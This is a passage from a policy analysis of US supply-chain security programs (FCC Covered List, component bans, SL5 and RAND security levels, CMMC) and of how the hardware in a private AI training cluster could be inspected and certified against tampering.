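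A product can pass these tests and still contain a malicious function, because the engineers don't examine its circuits or firmware. A Trojan that corrupts a model during training needn't increase the server's radio emissions. An implant with a hidden transmitter could pass if it didn't transmit during the test. The laboratory also tests only a sample, so it would miss an implant added to a later unit.

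Even the radio measurements depend on an honest laboratory. In 2025 the FCC adopted rules barring laboratories and certification bodies owned or controlled by companies on the Covered List, or by certain other organizations the government considers a threat. In the year before its July 2026 order, it removed 28 entities from the authorization system for improper conduct or for posing a national security risk. It now says it can't presume that suppliers using the declaration procedure follow the measurement rules or hire competent laboratories.

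These ownership rules are sensible, since a laboratory under a hostile government's control could falsify results or study a product before its release. But a trustworthy laboratory would still measure radio emissions, so it would be no more likely to find a Trojan.

### From named companies to foreign-made goods

Until December 2025, every entry on the list named a company. Since then, the FCC has added whole categories of goods based on where they are made. The main entries, from the list the FCC (2026) published on August 20, are:

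| Date added | Equipment or services | Defined by |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2021 | Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment; Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment for security-related uses | Company |
| March 25, 2022 | Kaspersky security products; services from China Mobile and China Telecom | Company |
| September 20, 2022 | Services from China Unicom and Pacific Networks | Company |
| July 23, 2024 | Kaspersky antivirus software, including copies built into other products | Company |
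| December 22, 2025 | Foreign-made drones and critical drone components | Place of production |
| March 23, 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Place of production |
| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots | Place of production |

The categories cover goods from every foreign country, although many people see China as the real target, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). To count as domestic, an inverter generally has to be made in the United States, with American parts accounting for more than 65 percent of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. The finding on routers is broader because it treats design and development as stages of production. A router assembled in Texas from an Asian company's design might count as foreign. The FCC has asked for comments on how to define "foreign-produced".

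Officials have already had to narrow some of the categories. They exempted certain drones within about two weeks of listing them, and later exempted toys. In August 2026 the FCC reversed part of its ban on inverters (Casper 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*).

A listing normally blocks only new models. When the FCC announced the July additions, it said they didn't stop retailers from importing and selling models that already had authorization, or owners from using them. The additions also didn't affect what federal agencies could buy or use.

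The FCC has been stricter with older entries. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure for ending the import and marketing of equipment it had already authorized, according to the Federal Register. BACL's *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes* reports that in June 2026 the FCC banned the import and marketing of previously authorized equipment that had joined the list in 2024 or earlier. A distributor can no longer import a Huawei switch, even if the FCC approved that model years ago. Under the October procedure, a company that already owns one can keep using it.

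The October 2025 order also barred changes to covered equipment. Once the FCC began listing whole categories of equipment, this rule would have stopped manufacturers from sending security updates to foreign-made routers already in people's homes. The FCC waived the rule for such updates, currently until January 2029, and has proposed making the exception permanent. It also let AT&T and others replace some router parts because of shortages. In October 2026 it granted Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

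### The ban on components

Before 2026, another company could usually put a Huawei chip in its own product and still get authorization. The FCC called this a loophole, since one component could compromise the whole device. In October 2025, the FCC stopped authorizing devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit. The July 2026 order extended the ban to devices that contain any "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company.

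The definition covers components that use digital techniques and a timing signal faster than 9,000 cycles per second. An accelerator's clock runs at more than a billion cycles per second, so the definition covers nearly every processor, memory chip and controller in a server. The FCC specifically mentions baseboard management controllers. Screws, cables and simple resistors are exempt. Software and firmware, which the FCC thought would be harder to police, are also exempt for now.

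The new rule bans a device containing a listed company's component only if the FCC would refuse to authorize the same device made entirely by that company. A network switch with a Huawei processor can't get authorization, because Huawei's own switches can't. The rule doesn't apply to components from companies that merely make products in a listed category, so a company that makes drones in France, for example, can still sell chips for use in other American products.

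The ban took effect on October 13, 2026. About a week later, the FCC barred two products that contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Like the purchasing bans, this ban applies even if no one has found a fault in the component.

The FCC, like defenders of the Pentagon's trusted-supplier program, argues that malicious changes to silicon can be "exceptionally difficult to detect." Its own authorization process would therefore be unlikely to find a Trojan in a device with no components from listed companies.

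Manufacturers have to work out where their components came from. The ban covers listed companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, but Wiley notes that there is no central list of every company whose components trigger it. Two trade associations, CTIA and ITI, complained that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague or too broad, and the FCC responded with its detailed definition.

The FCC expects the July order to cost companies up to $300 million at first and less than $40 million a year after that. It estimates that preventing even 1 percent of malicious cyber activity or network disruption would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the 1 percent is an illustration, not an estimate of how much the rules will prevent.

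To make the ban easier to enforce, the FCC has proposed that applicants for certification submit a signed list of a product's hardware and software components. The list would name the producer of each component and where it was made, and the applicant would have to report changes within 30 days. The FCC thinks gathering the hardware information could cost up to $10,000 per product, and that about half of the products seeking authorization already meet the proposed requirements.

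This requirement wouldn't cover most servers because they don't go through certification. But the FCC has also proposed registering products that use a supplier's declaration, and has asked whether those registrations should include the same lists. If it adopted both ideas, the government would have a record of the components in every new model of server. That record would still depend on what the supplier knew and chose to disclose.

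### Conditional Approval

A company whose foreign-made product falls into a listed category can apply for a Conditional Approval. Either the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for most of these categories, but only the Department of War can grant one for robots. According to Pillsbury, Conditional Approval was the only exemption the government offered for routers, inverters and robots when it listed them.

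The applicant sends its request to the FCC, but the departments decide whether the product poses an unacceptable risk. If they find that it doesn't, the FCC exempts it from the list and can authorize it as usual. The applicant must supply the information specified in the government's guidance and, according to Wiley, commit to a plan for moving the product's manufacturing to the United States.

The first approvals, in March 2026, went to drones or drone components from SiFly Aviation, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge Aero. In April, the Department of War approved routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and its subsidiary eero. The approvals cover specific models, and the router approvals are temporary.

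A Conditional Approval comes closer to certifying a commercial product than a decision not to ban it, because officials have considered a particular product model and concluded that its risk is acceptable. A foreign government or an AI developer could reasonably ask what those officials examined.

There is no public sign that the departments have to test the product. The FCC describes the process as an evaluation of the company's submission, and neither it nor Wiley mentions a laboratory examination. Both departments have technical experts and could still order one, but an outsider who saw only the approval wouldn't know whether they had. The production plan doesn't replace a test. If Netgear promised to build its next router in Ohio, for example, a buyer would learn nothing from that about the firmware in its current router.

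The exemption for certain inverters shows that officials can reach a favorable finding without testing anything. On August 19, 2026, the Department of War determined that foreign-produced inverters eligible for an American manufacturing tax credit did not pose the risks it had identified in July. It reasoned that Congress and the president had chosen to treat them as domestic products. The credit isn't available for products made with material assistance from certain prohibited foreign entities, so eligibility is some evidence about the supply chain, but it can be established without inspecting an inverter.

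The same determination also exempted inverters that can't connect to the electric grid, because a compromised one could do only local damage. This technical argument is about the consequences of an attack, so it could justify using an inverter without special precautions, but it isn't evidence that the inverter is free of malicious parts.

### How the FCC finds violations

Because the FCC relies heavily on applicants' statements, it may not notice a false one. In July 2026 it threatened to revoke the authorizations of Odyssey Robot, a company that had allegedly passed off foreign-made drones as American. The FCC discovered the alleged deception only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the application didn't require it to do, and that company denied assembling the drones.

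Relabeling causes similar trouble. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed flaws in Eken doorbell cameras that let hackers watch people's video. Radio tests weren't designed to detect such flaws. Soon afterward, a company called Converge Beauty obtained authorization for "electrically identical" cameras without submitting new test reports. Eken employees had signed the papers. The FCC later proposed fining Eken about $730,000 for false statements about its American agent, not for the security flaws.

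In July 2026, the FCC also proposed about $200,000 in fines against eight companies. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reports that the companies allegedly failed to answer letters about whether they had tried to sell restricted devices. The fines average about $25,000 per company, which might not worry a large manufacturer.

### Security or industrial policy

Critics suspect that the newer entries are partly meant to bring manufacturing back to the United States, and the rules give some support for this. A foreign-made router is on the list even if it comes from a close ally, and its maker can't get an exemption without promising to move production. The FCC also acknowledges that recent determinations included worries about dependence on foreign suppliers as well as about compromised communications.

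CCIA, the trade association that supported Anthropic in court, has published *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026). It also asked the FCC to take a more targeted approach (Jones, *CCIA Submits FCC Comments on Expanded Supply Chain Risk List*, 2026). Its members sell and depend on technology with global supply chains, so they have an interest in narrower rules. Jeydel's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* raises a separate concern that the Department of Commerce already has an office for managing the risks of foreign technology, and the FCC's activity leaves that office's purpose unclear.

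FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the July determinations as national security decisions by the executive branch. *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that he was still defending the larger list in October. The government's case for listing routers rests partly on attacks such as the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns. Officials also reasonably argue that dependence is itself dangerous, because a hostile country could cut off supplies during a crisis.

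Moving production to the United States could reduce that dependence, but it would do less to prevent the hacking. The determination on routers cites attackers who exploited vulnerabilities in consumer devices, and a careless American manufacturer can create such vulnerabilities too. If preventing these attacks were the only aim, the FCC could have required better security in all routers, wherever they were made.

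Other critics think the FCC hasn't gone far enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants it to ban all components from listed companies, not just those with digital logic. FDD (2026) warns that thousands of authorized devices with listed companies' components remain installed across the country. The FCC has proposed a wider component ban, but that ban alone wouldn't remove equipment already in use.

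### What the list covers in a data center

The categories based on place of production do not include AI accelerators, servers or the switches that connect them. NVIDIA's accelerators can therefore come from Taiwan without a Conditional Approval. The router category covers consumer-grade devices meant mainly for homes, and the FCC specifically excludes enterprise equipment. A data center might use listed inverters to connect its batteries to the grid or listed robots for security patrols, but this equipment would not run AI models.

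The entries for named companies apply more broadly. A developer can't import a new Huawei or ZTE network switch for its training cluster, even for a private building with no government work. A Hikvision security camera at the entrance may also be prohibited, because that entry covers cameras guarding critical infrastructure, and the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. A court struck down the FCC's original definition of critical infrastructure in 2024 as too broad, and the July order replaced it with a narrower one.

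It is harder to say how the component ban applies to a server. A Huawei management controller is plainly a logic-bearing component, but the ban would apply only if a complete Huawei server counted as covered telecommunications equipment, and a machine used only for computing might not. The answer is clearer for the cluster's switches and other network equipment. Scholars at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the FCC that risks from such components are especially pronounced in data centers.

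Memory from YMTC or CXMT doesn't trigger the ban, because neither company is on the list. That could change without new evidence about a particular memory chip. If the Department of War determined that communications equipment from those companies posed an unacceptable risk, the FCC would have to list it, and its component ban would then cover their chips in the same kinds of equipment.

Officials could also add foreign-made servers as a category. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* suggested that the router listing might signal broader action. If the same 65 percent threshold applied, most new AI servers would probably count as foreign because their most expensive chips come from Asia. Developers would then depend on Conditional Approvals for new server models, and the Department of War would have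 to decide whether to examine the hardware or accept a plan to build it in the United States.

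## Applying the programs to an AI training cluster

Suppose an American developer builds a cluster of 10,000 servers to train its next model. Each server has eight accelerators, so there are 80,000 in all. The developer buys the servers from a commercial manufacturer and runs them in its own building. It sells a chatbot to civilian agencies but has no military contracts, and it wants the government to certify that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

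The table shows what each of the five programs would examine, assuming that the developer has voluntarily adopted NIST's guidance.

| Part of the cluster | DMEA accreditation | NIST guidance | Council's orders | Section 889 | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | Nothing | Origin and signs of tampering | Maker, after a referral | Probably nothing | Radio emissions of a sample |
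| Circuit boards | Nothing | Signs of tampering, if ranked as critical | Maker, after a referral | Probably nothing | Radio emissions of a sample server |
| Management controllers | Nothing | Signs of tampering, if ranked as critical | Maker, after a referral | Unclear | Maker, if the server counts as telecommunications equipment |
| Network cards and switches | Nothing | Origin and signs of tampering | Maker, after a referral | Maker | Maker, and radio emissions of a sample |
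| Firmware | Nothing | Signatures and hashes, if the developer checks them | Maker, after a referral | Nothing separate | Nothing for now |
| Delivery and repairs | Nothing | Seals, and the state of servers on arrival | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The DMEA column is empty because the developer buys commercial parts, and no accredited plant appears to make chips this advanced. NIST's guidance could apply to every row, but the developer picks the methods and no government official checks the results.

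Most of the other entries concern the maker's identity. Three programs would involve checking who made a network card, but only the developer's own staff would have a reason to open one. An order from the council might not affect the cluster, because contractors only have to look for banned products in what they supply to the government or use in their federal work. The cluster could satisfy all five programs even if someone at a warehouse had put an implant in every network card.

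### The circuit boards under the chips

The programs leave out much of the supply chain for AI servers, including tools and materials used to make their circuit boards. These boards are becoming much harder to make. *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs underneath* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that servers such as those for NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra are pushing boards toward 78 layers. The denser material wears out drill bits ten times faster, and high-speed signals need unusually smooth copper foil. China is trying to dominate the supply of both the drill bits and the foil.

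Depending on China for drill bits threatens the supply of circuit boards more than their integrity, because a drill bit adds no circuitry to the board. Buying finished boards from a Chinese factory is riskier, since someone there could add a connection that lets the management controller read data it should never see, or bury a small component between the layers. A visual inspection would show only the board's outer surfaces, not the layers between them.

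If the main board in each of the 10,000 servers came from a Chinese factory with no tie to Huawei or the other companies in Section 889, the developer could use the boards and keep its civilian contracts. The FCC's component ban wouldn't apply, because the factory isn't on the Covered List and a bare board probably wouldn't count as "logic-bearing." The Department of War's coming ban on Chinese boards covers only what the department buys. The government would therefore have no reason to inspect the boards.

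In August 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a policy to halt imports of Chinese-made data center components, according to *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (Leong, 2026). *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Morales, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the restrictions in place that year and that China said it would respond if necessary. PCBAA, the association of American board makers, is promoting H.R. 3597, a bill in Congress that would provide grants and tax credits for making boards in the United States, according to a column at I-Connect007. Either measure could change where the developer's boards come from, but neither would require the boards to be tested.

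Testing a board is more practical than testing a chip. The wires on a board are typically tens of micrometers wide, thousands of times wider than the smallest features on an advanced chip, and X-rays can show them without destroying the board. A single X-ray would blur 78 layers of copper together, so a laboratory would have to scan the board from many angles. It could also electrically test pairs of contact points for connections that aren't in the design. Both methods require the server maker's design files, which are less sensitive than an accelerator's layout but still confidential.

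### How many servers to inspect

Inspectors would not take apart all 10,000 servers, so they would have to choose a sample. How much they learn depends on the number of servers in the cluster (N), the number that have been tampered with (k), the number inspected (n), and the chance that inspecting a tampered server detects the tampering (s).

Take one of the tampered servers. The chance that it ends up in a random sample is n/N, and the chance that the inspectors both choose it and notice the tampering is s × n/N. They therefore miss it with a probability of 1 − s × n/N. To find nothing at all, they have to miss every one of the k tampered servers, so the chance of finding at least one is about

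1 − (1 − s × n/N)^k

If ten of the 10,000 servers are compromised and inspection always detects a compromised server, checking 300 gives a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. Most attackers would accept those odds. The next table shows how many servers inspectors would have to check for a 95 percent chance.

| Tampered servers | Inspection always detects tampering | Inspection detects it 80 percent of the time |
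|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Can't reach 95 percent |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 3,240 |
| 100 | About 295 | About 370 |

Sampling works well against a careless attacker who compromises hundreds of servers, but poorly against one who needs only a single machine. A spy might be able to steal a model through one compromised server if it can reach the others over the cluster's network. With an 80 percent detection rate, even inspecting every server would leave a 20 percent chance of missing the compromised one.

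The chance that a cluster is clean after passing inspection also depends on how likely tampering was beforehand. It isn't necessarily 95 percent just because the inspection had a 95 percent chance of detecting tampering. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone had compromised ten servers and a 90 percent chance that nobody had tampered with any. If a flawless inspection of 300 servers found nothing, the chance of compromise would fall only to about 7.6 percent. If a flawless inspection of 2,590 servers found nothing, it would fall to about half a percent.

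The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that the attacker can't influence the choice. If the server maker picked the sample, or knew which machines would go to the inspectors, the result would provide very little assurance. The formula also assumes that nobody tampers with a server after the inspection. A technician who replaced a network card the next day could invalidate the finding for that machine.

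The detection rate is the hardest number to know, and it depends on the implant. Supply-chain sources have described trackers to the trade press that Wccftech says are as large as smartphones, and an inspector who opened the case would find nearly every tracker of that kind. A well-disguised chip would be much harder to spot. To estimate the rate, someone would have to plant realistic implants in test servers and count how many the inspectors found, and the result would apply only to the kinds of implant the testers had thought of.

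The formula treats failures as independent, which can be seriously misleading. Suppose the developer runs an automated check of parts and firmware on all 10,000 servers, and the check catches only 30 percent of the implants an attacker might use. According to the formula, it has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of ten tampered servers. But if all ten carry the same implant, the check will probably catch them all or miss them all, so the chance of finding any is closer to 30 percent. In the extreme case, a Trojan in the masks, every accelerator in the building would have it, so the chance of finding it would depend on the inspection method and not on how many of the 80,000 accelerators were inspected.

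The odds of detection are worse when the laboratory has to destroy what it examines. If it took one accelerator from each of 300 servers, it would examine 300 of the 80,000 accelerators. If an attacker had swapped the dies in ten accelerators, the laboratory would have less than a 4 percent chance of finding any of them. Searching for individual altered servers therefore requires methods that leave the servers working.

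Those methods take time too. If a team needed a day to examine one server thoroughly, ten teams would need 259 working days to examine 2,590. The developer could shorten the delay by having each batch inspected as it arrived, while earlier batches were already running, but it would then be training on hardware that might turn out to be compromised.

### Proposals for AI hardware

Several groups have proposed how a developer should protect a frontier model from spies, and all the main proposals cover hardware. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including information security staff from AI companies and the government, and set out five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft, each defined by the attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

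Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. For this level, RAND asks for "security-minded hardware sourcing" and says little more about hardware suppliers. SL4 is meant to protect against most operations by leading state hackers, and RAND says all hardware on the developer's devices should go through source-code auditing and validation. SL5 is meant to protect against the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. For SL5, RAND calls for formal verification of key hardware components, rigorous device inspections, and hardware that the developer either makes itself or gets from "an extremely reliable source." A developer that bought NVIDIA's accelerators would have to decide whether NVIDIA and all its suppliers fit that description. Designing its own chip wouldn't remove the problem, because another company would probably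 still manufacture it.

RAND said that SL5 was impossible at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND considered only theft, so its benchmarks don't cover a Trojan that quietly corrupts a model without leaking it, though many of the same measures would help.

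RAND has since extended this approach to the techniques developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack these secrets and proposes another five levels. Some of these secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which hardware inspection would not prevent.

The most detailed proposal for SL5 comes from a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. The task force wants American developers to be able to turn on this level of protection within months of deciding to (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). It published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker would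 call for LoA3, the Pentagon's highest level of assurance.

The draft tells a developer to assess a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Testers would check that the server's main processor can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator produces valid attestation reports, and that it rejects firmware without the maker's signature. These tests are useful, but they would only show that the security features work, and a chip with a Trojan could pass all of them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection, and they ask chip companies to guard against this throughout design and manufacture.

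For critical hardware, the draft also recommends physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. It doesn't give a sample size, so a developer could inspect five servers or 5,000 and say it had followed the standard.

Current accelerators don't meet all the requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the server's main processor rather than on the accelerator itself. Commercial chipmakers also don't design against physical attacks. The draft advises developers to tell chip companies what they need before a chip's design is finished, because these features can't be added later. The task force hopes developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it lists whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question.

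Developers may not do all this on their own. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't be enough, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. This seems right for the highest security level, because a company bears the cost of an inspection and any delay, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others.

Congress has started to act, but only for military systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems and make contractors follow it. The framework must address tampering and supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a high standard for a commercial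 company.

It is less clear how much of the hardware Section 1513 covers. The law applies to AI systems that the department acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying them. Its examples are source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software. A training cluster could count as an associated component, and the reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress had some hardware in mind. But the department could also write a framework that barely covers accelerators.

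Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) separately called for a department-wide policy on AI security and a report by August 31, 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the report was supposed to identify gaps in current practice and recommend any new legal powers the department needed. Officials could have used the report to request authority to inspect a contractor's training hardware.

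### Two schemes that already issue findings

These proposals rely on two existing schemes in which an outside assessor examines a company or its product and reaches a formal finding. One covers cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. The other covers defense contractors' computer security.

NIST runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program with its Canadian counterpart. A maker hires an accredited laboratory to test its module against a federal standard, FIPS 140-3, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The certificate names the hardware and firmware versions that the laboratory tested, so buyers can check whether theirs match. Agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information, which gives makers a good reason to pay for the tests.

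The SL5 draft uses these certificates for the equipment that encrypts traffic between a developer's buildings. It requires validation to at least Level 3 of the standard's four levels, which includes protection against physical tampering. It also requires two encryptors in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues note that the government and its contractors can buy encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, but that private developers normally can't.

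A program like the one for cryptographic modules could give the developer a certificate for a specific accelerator and firmware version. One set of tests would serve every buyer, and an outsider could look up exactly what the laboratory had examined. But a cryptographic module is a small, clearly bounded part of a computer, and testers mostly check that it does what the standard requires. An accelerator could encrypt data correctly while a Trojan elsewhere on the chip copied the data before encryption.

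The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) examines companies instead of products, to verify that defense contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their networks. RAND included the program's highest level among its benchmarks for SL3. In Section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework on existing programs such as CMMC where feasible, which is why Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes the law in terms of CMMC.

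An assessor following this model could visit the server maker and check how it protects its board designs, its firmware and the key it uses to sign updates. The assessor could do the same at the developer's own building. Neither visit would involve examining any accelerators. The checks would make it harder for an attacker to learn the design or send a malicious update, and product testing can't provide that kind of assurance.

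CMMC also shows that outside assessment is hard to sustain. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to require third-party certification but kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Many contractors would have needed an independent assessment from November 10 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). Officials wanted to reduce cost and complexity for smaller companies.

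The program also had only around 100 assessors in May, and experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said it needed thousands to bring down fees and waiting times. In October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the Pentagon builds its AI framework on CMMC while outside assessments are suspended, an AI contractor might be able to meet the requirements by assessing itself.

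### Who could certify a private cluster

No US agency appears to have legal authority to certify the hardware in a private training cluster. None of the five programs grants that authority, and JFAC's laboratories work for the military. Section 1513 applies only to systems that the Pentagon acquires and to the companies that develop, deploy, store or host them under an agreement with the Pentagon.

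The SL5 draft borrows its rules for buildings from the government's standard for rooms that hold closely guarded intelligence. A government official accredits those rooms, but under the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and leave the question open. They also note that private companies can't use the Trusted Foundry program unless they are contracting for the government.

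A developer could get closer to a government finding by taking on military work. If it trained a model for the Pentagon, officials could write inspections of the cluster into the contract. If the work was classified, the government would also have to approve the building where it took place. That approval would cover the walls, the locks and the people with access, but the developer would still need separate evidence about the chips.

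The developer might also ask a government laboratory to examine some of its hardware under a cooperative research agreement, the kind of arrangement DMEA uses when it sponsors a supplier's clearance. The laboratory could report what it found in those machines, but the report wouldn't have the legal standing of a certificate, and the laboratory would have no duty to return after the next firmware update. The developer is also free to hire a private laboratory and publish the results. Congress would probably have to give an agency the job of ruling on the whole cluster on the government's behalf.

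### A combined scheme and the objections to it

Congress could ask that agency to combine the methods these programs use separately. Before the developer placed its order, an accredited laboratory would review the accelerator's design and take apart a few units to check that they match it. Outside assessors would visit the server maker, which would sign a parts record for each server. The developer's technicians would check all 10,000 records on delivery. Independent inspectors would then open a random sample of the servers, and take new samples after large repairs or firmware updates. The certificate would list the versions tested, the number of servers inspected, the estimated detection rate for each kind of implant, and an expiry date.

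The main argument for combining the methods is that an attacker would have to get past several unrelated checks. The signed records would expose most swapped parts, the laboratory would look for a Trojan common to every chip, and the random inspections would catch some of the implants the records missed. Large buyers already want this kind of help. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a presentation in which engineers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers have to verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. At the same NIST event, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication from production-line data, without destroying the chips. If the method works for leading processes, a foundry could apply it to far more chips than a laboratory could photograph.

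Destroying accelerators for inspection would add little to the cluster's hardware cost. If each accelerator cost $40,000, the 80,000 in the cluster would cost $3.2 billion, and destroying 100 of them would waste $4 million, or 0.125 percent of the total. Skilled labor would cost more, especially for the design review, but every buyer of the same accelerator could share that expense. A small developer with 50 servers would find the inspections much harder to afford and might reasonably ask for a simpler scheme.

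Delay is more serious. If the accelerators had a useful life of four years, leaving them idle for a month would waste about $67 million of their value, and a competitor could use the month to get ahead. Congress worried about delay even for military systems, and in Section 1513 it told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of better security against the harm of slowing AI development. Inspectors could avoid most of the idle time by testing the product early and checking servers in batches, but only if there were enough inspectors. CMMC struggled to find assessors for ordinary office networks, and far fewer people can interpret an electron microscope image of a 3-nanometer chip.

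Chip designers would object to sharing their layouts and code, although makers of cryptographic modules already show confidential design documents to testing laboratories. An accelerator's design is worth far more than a cryptographic module's, and a laboratory holding the designs of several competing chips would become a prime target for spies. The designer could instead host the reviewers on its own premises and let them take away only their conclusions. That would protect the files, but everyone else would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

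The hardest objection to answer is that the government has interests of its own. Governments that interfere with supply chains tend to consider it justifiable and legal for intelligence, law enforcement or military purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). RAND notes that the United States also has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a newly discovered software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. An agency that examined accelerators on a developer's behalf might find a weakness that American intelligence would like to exploit in the same chips abroad, and it might not tell the developer.

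The government could also use a certificate as a bargaining tool. The Department of War excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its contract terms. If a similar department could withhold a certificate that a developer needed to train its models, the developer would have to consider whether it might lose the certificate over an unrelated dispute. Congress could reduce this risk by having a civilian agency with no AI contracts of its own issue the certificates, publishing the criteria, and letting developers appeal.

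Those protections might satisfy an American company, but a foreign government would want to take part itself. Its experts could help choose the random sample. For example, each side could commit to a secret number and reveal it only after the other had committed, and the two numbers together would determine which servers the inspectors opened. Neither government could then steer the inspectors away from a compromised machine. But the foreign experts still couldn't judge the chips inside without access to the accelerator's design.
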